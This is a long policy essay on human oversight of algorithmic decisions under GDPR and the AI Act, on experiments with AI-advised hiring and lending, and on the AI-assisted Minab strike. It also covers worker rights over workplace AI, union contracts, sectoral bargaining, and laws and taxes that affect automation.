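Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having somebody sign whatever the program produces. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes official guidance that rejects human involvement that is a "token gesture" and decisions that somebody has merely "rubber-stamped".

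The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the Schufa case. Schufa is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a bank refused OQ a loan based on information from Schufa, OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. Schufa described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

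The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this conclusion depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa's role would be merely preparatory and Article 22 would not cover it. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the individual never invokes it.

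The ruling focuses on what happens after the program produces a score, which is more informative than a reviewer's job title or signature. If a hiring program marks 2,000 applicants for rejection and a recruiter rejects all 2,000, the program has probably made the decision. The court set no threshold, so it is less clear who made the decision if she keeps 300 of them. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that she is approving the program's recommendations without review, because a recruiter should accept most of a good program's advice. An inspector could check by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many she catches.

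Article 22 does not apply to a decision with real human involvement, so the applicant loses that article's special rights, including information about the logic of an automated decision. Adding a competent reviewer therefore gives the employer a legal advantage, but it helps the applicant only if the reviewer makes better decisions than the program would alone.

### How people judge an algorithm's advice

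In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They trained programs to predict who would do well. Then, in the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen candidates had performed.

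The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 chose candidates without AI. Another 474 saw advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Everyone with a program saw how it had graded each characteristic of each candidate and learned whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

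The professionals followed the two programs about equally often, but rarely let either sway them. Even when a program clearly preferred one candidate, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Even so, this weak influence changed the outcome. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI, showed no such preference with the fair program, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair program did not remove the bias over nationality.

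Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people overrode the fair program partly to favour the kinds of candidate they preferred. Their data support a modest version of that claim. Professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a program as without one, so the program seems to have neither removed nor strengthened existing prejudices.

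The finding is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), because the generic program influenced these overseers even though they had both a warning and an explanation. The experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done with neither, because everyone who used that program was warned. It was also an online task with only a few euros at stake, and people may take more care when choosing a colleague. In follow-up sessions with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission proposed the AI Act, but its own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

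In another experiment, which its researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, participants did not learn to disregard a program's poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how it worked. The same article gives cases in which oversight succeeded. Drivers have taken over from autonomous cars in danger, child welfare staff have corrected mistaken advice, and millions of users have spotted false statements by chatbots. In each case the person probably had evidence that did not come from the machine, such as a view of the road or knowledge of the family, whereas an explanation only gives the reviewer more of the machine's output.

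Better evidence on hiring is still scarce. Kaya and Bogers (2026) set out to compare the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people using AI, and found that few earlier studies had measured all three. In one of the two experiments above, people gave too little weight to the advice, and in the other they gave it too much. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial resemble the first group, as they gained little from a model that outperformed them. A rule requiring reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore improve decisions in some workplaces and worsen them in others.

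### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others emphasize officials' power to overrule the software, and others require human input to be "meaningful". After reviewing research on automation bias, overrides and explanations, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that all of these policies rely on.

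He argues that the rules then make matters worse. A promise of human review can make a faulty program look acceptable, so an agency adopts software it should have rejected. The promise also shifts blame to the reviewer. When the program in the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, its vendor can say that it only makes recommendations, and the office can point to the reviewer who approved the refusal, even though she had the least control over the program and only 12.6 seconds to decide.

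The argument about blame is persuasive, because a rule that names a final decision-maker also identifies someone to hold responsible. The argument about legitimacy is harder to prove, because a survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have rejected their software without the promise of a review. Some might have bought it and let it run unsupervised.

One reply is to keep human oversight but require evidence that it works. The researchers in *The Parliament Magazine* want the AI Act to mandate such tests, and Green would make agencies produce the evidence before they adopt an algorithm. A useful test would measure the person and the program together. Suppose the program is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after her review is

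p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f.

In the benefits office, *p* is 5 per cent, or 100 wrong decisions out of 2,000. If the reviewer catches half of them, 50 remain. But if she also overturns 3 per cent of the 1,900 correct decisions, she adds 57 new mistakes, for a total of 107. Her review helps only if she overturns fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the correct decisions. If the program improved until it was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, that limit would fall to about 0.5 per cent. As programs improve, human review becomes harder to justify on accuracy, unless the reviewer improves too or sees only the cases she is likely to judge better than the program.

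Green's larger proposal moves oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This is a form of "human in command" in which the public is in charge, and it places responsibility on the people who chose the system. Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to monitor outcomes and check how reviewers use their power to override.

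Institutions can also fail, as New York City did in enforcing its hiring audit law. Moreover, Green's proposal concerns governments, and a private employer has no electorate to consult. Cases its designers did not foresee will arise even in a well-chosen program, and the claimants will need someone with the power to correct the decision. Institutional review therefore works better as a condition for relying on human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

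### The strike on a school in Minab

Human oversight is under more time pressure in war than in any benefits office. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The AI Act does not apply to the case, since it excludes military systems even within the EU.

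The two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it. We cannot tell how long anybody looked at the school from the average rate of about one target every 86 seconds, because many teams worked at once and planners had chosen some of the targets long before.

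An unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

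In an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school, but analysts missed the signs or failed to update the database. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The New York Times (2026) also reported in March that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error.

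A letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine cites reports that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that a note identifying the site as a school was missed and that databases did not share information properly.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People let the record go out of date, and software may then have quickly included the error in a strike plan. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but even a conscientious officer will confirm the mistake if he checks a recommendation against the same outdated record. Such an officer needs independent information, which a machine might have supplied in this case. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles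 Times* that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

Removing AI would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven selected the school or only displayed an old entry, how long the reviewers had, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. Some of this evidence may not exist. Airwars reported in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that when journalists asked about other airstrikes, an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether they had involved AI. Larry Lewis, a former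 government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

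## Giving workers a say in how AI is used

The reviewer in the benefits office had 12.6 seconds for each claim because other people had chosen the program and set her workload. She could have told them beforehand that the time was too short. The table ranks four ways workers can influence such decisions, from weakest to strongest, and illustrates each with a call centre that wants software to record and grade its staff's calls.

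| Channel | What the employer must do | What staff can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell staff before switching the software on | Complain or leave |
| Consultation | Ask for their views before deciding | Argue their case, which the employer may reject |
| Bargaining | Negotiate terms with their representatives | Withhold agreement and, where the law allows, strike |
| Design or veto | Let staff help to specify the software, or obtain their consent | Change the software or stop it |

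The ranking is based on workers' formal rights, which can differ from their influence in practice. A well-organised union may gain more from consultation than a weak one gains from bargaining, and workers may design an excellent tool that no employer buys.

### Norway's data agreements

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo studied planning and data processing with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest. In *The Trade Unions* (1975), they called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces participatory design to work of this kind, which began in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories in 1970.

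Norwegian unions then wrote rights over computer systems into national agreements with employers. The main union confederation, LO, and the employers' confederation, N.A.F., had a general agreement on "systems based on data machines", and their *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978) linked it to the ordinary rules of the workplace. Staff could elect shop stewards specifically for computer systems. Each firm had to discuss with its stewards what personal information it could record about employees, how it would store the information and what it could use it for. Management also had to consult a works council on major investments, changes in production methods and reorganisations, early enough for the council's opinion to affect the decision.

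The council's opinion did not bind the firm, which only had to consider it and report back. Management could also demand complete secrecy about its plans, so a council member might know that a new system threatened colleagues' jobs and be unable to warn them. Workers could not strike while a collective agreement was in force. Overall, the rules gave workers a strong form of consultation and some bargaining over data.

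Nygaard told a 1980 seminar in New Zealand that technology agreements covered 90 per cent of Norwegian workplaces, according to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*. He said their main provisions were rights to information, to retraining and to take part in developing systems. The figure does not show how often workers used these rights. The 2022–25 agreement published by LO and the employers' federation Virke (2023) still includes a framework agreement on technological development and computer systems.

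### Printers who designed their own tools

Rights to discuss new equipment helped unions less than they had hoped, because a system's design had already settled much of how people would work with it by the time it reached the workplace. A 1980 Swedish research programme, quoted in *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), described existing technology as an "insurmountable barrier" to the unions' demands for skilled and meaningful work. Its organisers wanted unions to develop their own technology rather than merely soften the effects of employers' technology.

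The result was UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986. The name is a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's perspective. Computers were about to replace the manual typesetting and page layout on which newspaper printers had built their trade. About fifteen people took part, among them computer scientists, work researchers and activists from graphic workers' unions in the Nordic countries. They worked in four stages:

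1. The printers and researchers taught each other their trades, so that the researchers understood how a page came together and the printers understood what a computer might do.
2. They acted out future layout work using mock-ups and prototypes. Some of the mock-ups were made of cardboard, which let a printer show where a screen or control got in the way without having to read a technical diagram.
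3. They wrote down what the printers needed as requirement specifications, published in 1983. Unions used these in bargaining with employers over new equipment.
4. They studied a pilot version of the image system in real production at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, as the retrospective *Co-operative Design* describes. A Swedish supplier was developing the equipment.

The second stage addressed a problem that surveys and meetings do not solve, which is that skilled people often cannot list everything they know. But they notice at once when a tool prevents them from using that knowledge.

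In 1985, the American magazine *Technology Review* was enthusiastic about the UTOPIA project. Ehn, who led the project, later quoted the magazine's editorial in *NowHere*: "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world." That did not happen, and although the researchers considered UTOPIA a success as a single demonstration, they blamed a lack of cooperation between unions for ending their dream of a new Scandinavian model of technological development.

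Lundin's account suggests a deeper reason. Few workers elsewhere had a sympathetic employer, a sympathetic supplier and a government willing to pay. In this project, the supplier, Liber, belonged to the Swedish state, and most of the money came from two public bodies. *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic newspaper, and the other site, the Danish newspaper *Information*, belonged to its staff. Cheap page-layout programs for personal computers also appeared late in the project, after it had presented its results in 1984, and publishers could buy them without consulting print workers. This difficulty is greater with AI, because thousands of employers buy access to the same few models. Call centre staff can help decide what the software records and who sees the grades, but they have little influence over the model that produces the grades.

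An observer noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations much more than those in English-speaking countries had. This cannot be attributed to UTOPIA, since Sweden also had powerful unions and, from 1976, a law giving employees a right to take part in company decisions. The project's methods lasted better than its political aims. User participation became central to Scandinavian system design, but designers can invite users to try a prototype without giving them any power over whether the employer installs it.

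### What German and EU law require

German employees have one of the strongest legal rights over workplace software. In any private workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there, including non-union members. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions do not matter. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers a great deal of AI.

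If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding ruling. The council therefore has a temporary veto followed by a form of compulsory arbitration. In the call centre, the council might obtain a rule that supervisors see only team averages, or that nobody may use a grade to dismiss someone.

Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI. The employer pays, but it and the council must still agree on the expert and the fee. The expert can help the council understand a system well enough to comment on it, which addresses a practical weakness of the older Scandinavian rights.

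The monitoring right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser and their own accounts without its council's agreement, because the company could not see how they used it. The right also covers only surveillance, so a council can restrict what software records about call handlers but cannot use section 87 to stop the company from replacing them with a chatbot. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, though those that do tend to be large.

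Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act applies more widely but gives workers much less say. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, but does not have to ask what they think. High-risk uses include hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour and monitoring performance, so the call centre's software would probably count, but a program that drafts an accountant's letters would not. The duty starts in December 2027. Member states may keep or adopt rules that favour workers more, as Germany has.

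The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to workers and their representatives. They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A courier who challenges such a decision must get a written reply within two weeks. Platforms must consult representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must normally pay for an expert to help the representatives.

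EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a courier there generally cannot enforce it in court against a private platform and has to rely on older national rules. Some of those rules are useful, such as Spain's requirement since 2021 that all companies, not just platforms, tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate. The directive covers only platform work, so a warehouse employee gets none of its rights, even if their software works exactly like a courier's app.

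### What unions have won in contracts

Collective agreements can cover matters these laws leave out, including whether a machine may do the work at all. Three recent cases involve very different technologies.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the three-year contract that followed, AI cannot count as a writer, and AI-generated text cannot count as source material, which partly determines a writer's pay and credit. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. The contract does not stop studios from commissioning fewer scripts, and it leaves open whether they can train models on writers' existing work.

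**East Coast docks.** Dockworkers from Maine to Texas went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their six-year contract, ratified in February 2025, rules out fully automated terminals and equipment but allows semi-automated machinery on conditions that protect union jobs. These terms come much closer to a veto than the writers' contract does, but they expire in 2030.

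In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's South Korean union declared that none of the company's new humanoid robots would enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai had just announced plans to use the Atlas robot, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, from 2028, starting at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union does not represent the workers. An international company can thus introduce a technology first where no union can object, and later use the results to argue for installing it elsewhere.

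The writers and dockers won their terms because they could stop production, which few American workers can do. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, points out that only 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to unions, and that unions are particularly weak in the industries most exposed to AI. He also notes that different workers would use bargaining power differently. Screenwriters wanted to protect the creative part of their job, but others might accept more AI in return for higher pay or a four-day week, or be glad to lose a tedious task. A law that set the same limits for everyone would not allow for these differences.

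### Whether a say changes the outcome

The best causal evidence on worker power concerns company boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a sudden change in German law to study the effects of giving workers board seats. Germany had required companies with shares to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994 it abolished this rule for new companies but kept it for those already incorporated. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them probably resulted from whether workers had seats.

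Companies with worker seats on their boards built up at least as much capital as other companies, and possibly more, although many economists would have expected owners to invest less for fear that workers would claim the returns. The seats had no effect on wages or on the share of income going to workers. Giving workers a minority voice therefore seems neither to discourage investment in new machinery nor to secure them a larger share of what it produces. The study covers boards on which workers are an outvoted minority, and boards rarely choose software. A works council with a right to block a particular system might have quite different effects.

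*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and three other economists, compared German regions whose industries used more or fewer robots between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but growth in services made up for the loss. Existing factory workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The decline in manufacturing jobs instead affected young people, because factories created fewer jobs for them to enter.

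The economists used robot adoption in other countries to separate the technology's effects from local conditions, which gave them good grounds for a causal claim about robots. They did not test the effect of giving workers a say. Works councils and unions may explain why German factories retrained people they could have dismissed, but a shortage of skilled workers or the cost of dismissal may also explain it. The study compared German regions under the same labour law, so it could not show what difference that law made.

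Surveys cover AI more directly but support weaker conclusions. In 2022 the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Where employers consulted staff or their representatives about new technology, workers were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. This correlation doesn't show that consultation caused the improvements, because well-run firms probably consult more and also choose better software, and a firm that plans to use AI to cut jobs has a reason not to consult. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses a case study of Deutsche Telekom to argue that strong worker rights encourage employers to choose AI that complements skills. A single case can show how this might happen but can't establish how common it is.

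No comparable experiment has isolated the effect of a right to bargain over AI, so its economic benefits are still uncertain. The case for such a right therefore rests partly on fairness and on workers' knowledge of their own jobs.

### American plans to bargain across whole industries

Most American unions bargain with one employer at a time, so a company that accepts costly limits on AI may lose business to a rival that has accepted none. Sectoral bargaining avoids this by setting terms for every employer in an industry. In 2026 the AFL-CIO endorsed sectoral bargaining for the first time, according to *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026). The federation had earlier called for more collective bargaining in its supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

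Block and Sachs head a labour law centre at Harvard University that published a model law for American states in July. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026) would work as follows in a state with 50,000 delivery drivers:

1. A union shows that it has the support of 200 drivers. Employers must then give it drivers' contact details and allow it up to two hours a year of paid time to explain their rights.
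2. When 1,000 drivers support it, a state Labor Standards Board certifies the union to bargain for the sector. The board can appoint someone to represent the employers if none come forward.
3. The two sides must reach agreement on pay and benefits, and also on job losses or changes caused by AI, on monitoring, and on the use of AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal. The board provides independent technologists free of charge to check claims about the technology.
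4. If there is no deal after six months, either side can require mediation or arbitration. After three more months, either can ask the board to set the terms. The board may do so only if most of the drivers who vote agree, unless one side has seriously and persistently bargained in bad faith.
5. Drivers vote on any agreement the two sides reach. Once approved, it applies to every employer in the sector for three to five years.

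The second step is the most open to criticism. The threshold is 1,000 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less, so in this example 2 per cent of the drivers can start negotiations for all of them. Alex MacDonald, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, argues in *Guest post by Littler attorney Alex MacDonald on Sectoral Bargaining* that the proposal abandons the usual claim to be about workers' choice. The other 98 per cent can reject a deal in the later votes, which partly meets his objection, but they would have had little part in choosing who negotiated it. The board also leans towards labour, with two members from unions, one from employers, three from the public and the state's labour commissioner in the chair.

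Another clause could weaken the protections on AI. Employers must match the agreement "in the aggregate", so a generous term can make up for a poor one. A delivery company might argue that it pays enough above the minimum to justify more surveillance than the agreement allows. Drivers who cared more about privacy than pay would then lose the protection they had voted for, unless the board refused to let higher pay make up for weaker privacy.

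Federal law is the largest obstacle. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs union rights for most private employees, and courts have held that it prevents states from setting up their own systems for these employees, a rule known as pre-emption. States can legislate only for people the Act leaves out, such as farm workers, domestic workers and drivers classed as independent contractors. Some have begun to do so. Block and Sachs report that 70,000 ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts won a union in the spring of 2026, and that a union in California gathered enough support in August to trigger recognition under a law covering more than 800,000 drivers. Neither system covers programmers, accountants or call handlers, whose work is more exposed to language models.

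The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November, proposes that Congress lift federal pre-emption so that states can make their own rules for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, had warned against loosening pre-emption two months earlier in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026). She points out that pre-emption also stops hostile states from undermining unions, and that more Americans live in states under full Republican control than under full Democratic control. The institute's proposal is narrower than the general change she opposed, so it would put fewer existing rights at risk. Congress would still have to word it so that states could only add to workers' bargaining rights.

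Rhinehart instead proposes making it easier for workers to demand joint bargaining with several employers under the existing federal Act. The National Labor Relations Board would have to grant the demand unless an employer could show that it was impossible. The change would reach office workers as well as drivers, but only where unions already had members or could recruit them. It would also have to pass Congress, which has repeatedly failed to strengthen union law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November, also starts with federal law and backs the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill to make organising easier.

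Standards boards are a weaker alternative that does not depend on a union winning members. California's Fast Food Council, which includes representatives of workers and employers, can set binding standards on pay, conditions and safety. Ramamurti suggests similar bodies for computer programming, finance and human resources. Rhinehart accepts that boards can improve conditions but does not think they can replace unions, because workers on a board have no organisation that can strike or check what happens in each workplace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects that unions use such boards to make rules for whole sectors when they should be bargaining with private employers.

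### Blocked machines and missing seats

Workers with a veto may block changes that would benefit everyone else. Whether they do depends partly on who receives the gains. Suppose a new crane would save a port $10 million a year and cost its dockers $6 million in wages. If the port keeps the whole saving, it can offer the dockers $7 million and both sides gain. But if competition forces it to pass $8 million on to customers through lower charges, it has only $2 million left to offer. The dockers will then refuse the crane even though its benefits exceed its costs, because the customers who would gain most have no part in the negotiation.

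The East Coast contract may have such a cost, since it rules out full automation however large the saving. Other evidence is less worrying. German companies with workers on their boards invested no less than others, and Ramamurti reports that Norwegian labour groups have supported automation in exchange for guarantees on training, wages or new jobs. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage* quotes an observer who finds that workers resist "unilateral deployment", not the technology itself. This is plausible for tools that make a job easier, but less so for a machine that ends the job. In that case the employer has to offer enough to replace years of wages, and workers have to believe the offer. A government that wanted the crane could add some of the customers' gains to the offer.

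The other weakness is the coverage of workers outside unions. Works councils and sectoral agreements cover non-members, and a general legal duty would cover more. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes that employers be required to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. This would help the office workers whom unions have barely reached, although staff without an organisation find it hard to judge a technical proposal or press an objection.

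None of these arrangements gives job seekers a vote, though they may have the most to lose. When German factories installed robots, existing workers stayed but young people found fewer openings, and American firms have recently cut junior hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. A union can meet its members' wishes by accepting a deal that protects their jobs but reduces hiring. The Harvard model law requires negotiations to cover the use of AI in hiring, but only people already working in the sector can vote on the result.

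*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring them into regular contact with people out of work. That might make union leaders pay more attention to job seekers, though employed members would probably still outnumber them. A more direct remedy is to add a clause to the collective agreement that protects newcomers, for example by requiring an employer that installs AI to keep taking on a fixed number of trainees each year. Existing members would have to give up something else to get that clause.

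## Laws and taxes on replacing workers

Laws and taxes can apply to employers that haven't signed a collective agreement and help people who aren't represented by a union. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts such measures into four groups by purpose.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of work to buy time, without discouraging the use of AI in general | Reserving tasks for people, requiring notice of layoffs, restricting dismissal |
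| Steers | Influence employers and workers to make choices that leave jobs less vulnerable | Taxes, government purchasing, recruitment into nursing and skilled trades |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work or pay | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work, or who shares in the wealth machines produce | A shorter working week, guaranteed income, public wealth funds |

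One measure can belong to several groups. A tax on layoffs would slow automation, change employers' choices and raise money for people out of work.

### Tasks reserved for people

In August 2025 Illinois reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bans anyone from offering AI-conducted therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and, with the patient's written consent, transcribe sessions. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or detect patients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. A second Illinois law bars community colleges from using AI as a course's only source of instruction. Brookings reports similar bills in other states for media workers, schoolteachers and truck drivers.

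The therapy law protects a task, not a number of jobs, so a clinic that uses software for notes and billing could treat the same patients with fewer therapists. It is also unclear when a general chatbot's advice to an unhappy user becomes therapy. People who cannot find or afford a therapist may lose a cheap substitute, and they will be worse off if it would have helped them.

Supporters defended the law mainly as a way to protect patients. Safety is a persuasive reason to reserve a task for people while they do it better than machines, but it could become a reason to automate the task if machines become better at it. A law requiring human truck drivers would then need another justification, such as protecting the drivers' incomes, and voters would have to decide how many extra accidents or how much extra cost they would accept to keep the law.

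### Notice and dismissal

American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. Since 1988 the federal WARN Act has required those with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but they don't have to say whether machines will do the work. In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox about automation to its own notice form. Reporters who later reviewed the filings found no company that had ticked it. Employers have little reason to do so, because it invites bad publicity and they are unlikely to be contradicted if they leave the box blank.

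A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Fortune, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also cover positions that employers left unfilled because of AI. This matters because payroll data suggest that young people have been hurt mainly by reduced hiring. Employers would decide for themselves whether AI was the reason, and the bill would not protect anyone's job.

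Chinese law is stricter, because an employer needs a legal ground to dismiss someone. Two published cases have tested whether AI supplies one.

A Beijing case from December 2025 involved a man named Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection with AI, closed his department and dismissed him. It relied on article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal when a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. The arbitrators ruled against the company, reasoning that it had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk of that choice on to its worker.

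An April 2026 court case in Hangzhou concerned an employee named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When the models took over much of his work, his employer offered him another post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him after he refused it. The court held that AI had not made his contract impossible to perform, and that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

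These rulings restrict employers less than they appear to. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes two months' pay for each year of service, double the usual severance, unless the worker asks for the job back. After ten years that is 20 months' pay instead of 10, which a large enough saving from replacing the worker would cover. Article 41 of the same law also allows an employer to lay off at least 20 people, or a tenth of the staff, because of major technological innovation. The employer must first try to change their contracts, consult the workforce and report its plan to the authorities. A company may therefore find it easier to justify replacing a whole department than a single employee. Published cases guide other Chinese tribunals but don't bind them.

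Under France's labour code, by contrast, technological change is a valid economic reason for dismissal, but the employer must first try to retrain the worker or find her another post. The rule lets machines take over jobs but puts the first cost of adjustment on the employer.

### How tax can favour a machine

Laws that slow automation do not change employers' reasons for automating, some of which come from the tax system. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 per cent of labour income in the United States. The tax rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms.

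Suppose a worker will do a task for $75 after tax, while a machine uses $80 worth of resources to do it. The machine is slightly less efficient. With tax at 25 per cent of the price of labour and 5 per cent of the price of the machine, the employer compares these costs:

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $75.00 | $80.00 |
| Tax | $25.00 | $4.21 |
| Cost to the employer | $100.00 | $84.21 |
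| Cost to the employer if both rates were 25 per cent | $100.00 | $106.67 |

The employer saves $15.79 by buying the machine, even though the task now uses $5 more in resources. The government collects $4.21 instead of $25. If the tax rates were equal, the employer would keep the worker. This example is simplified. Real capital taxes fall on the return a machine earns, not on its whole price, so the tax on the machine would be even smaller.

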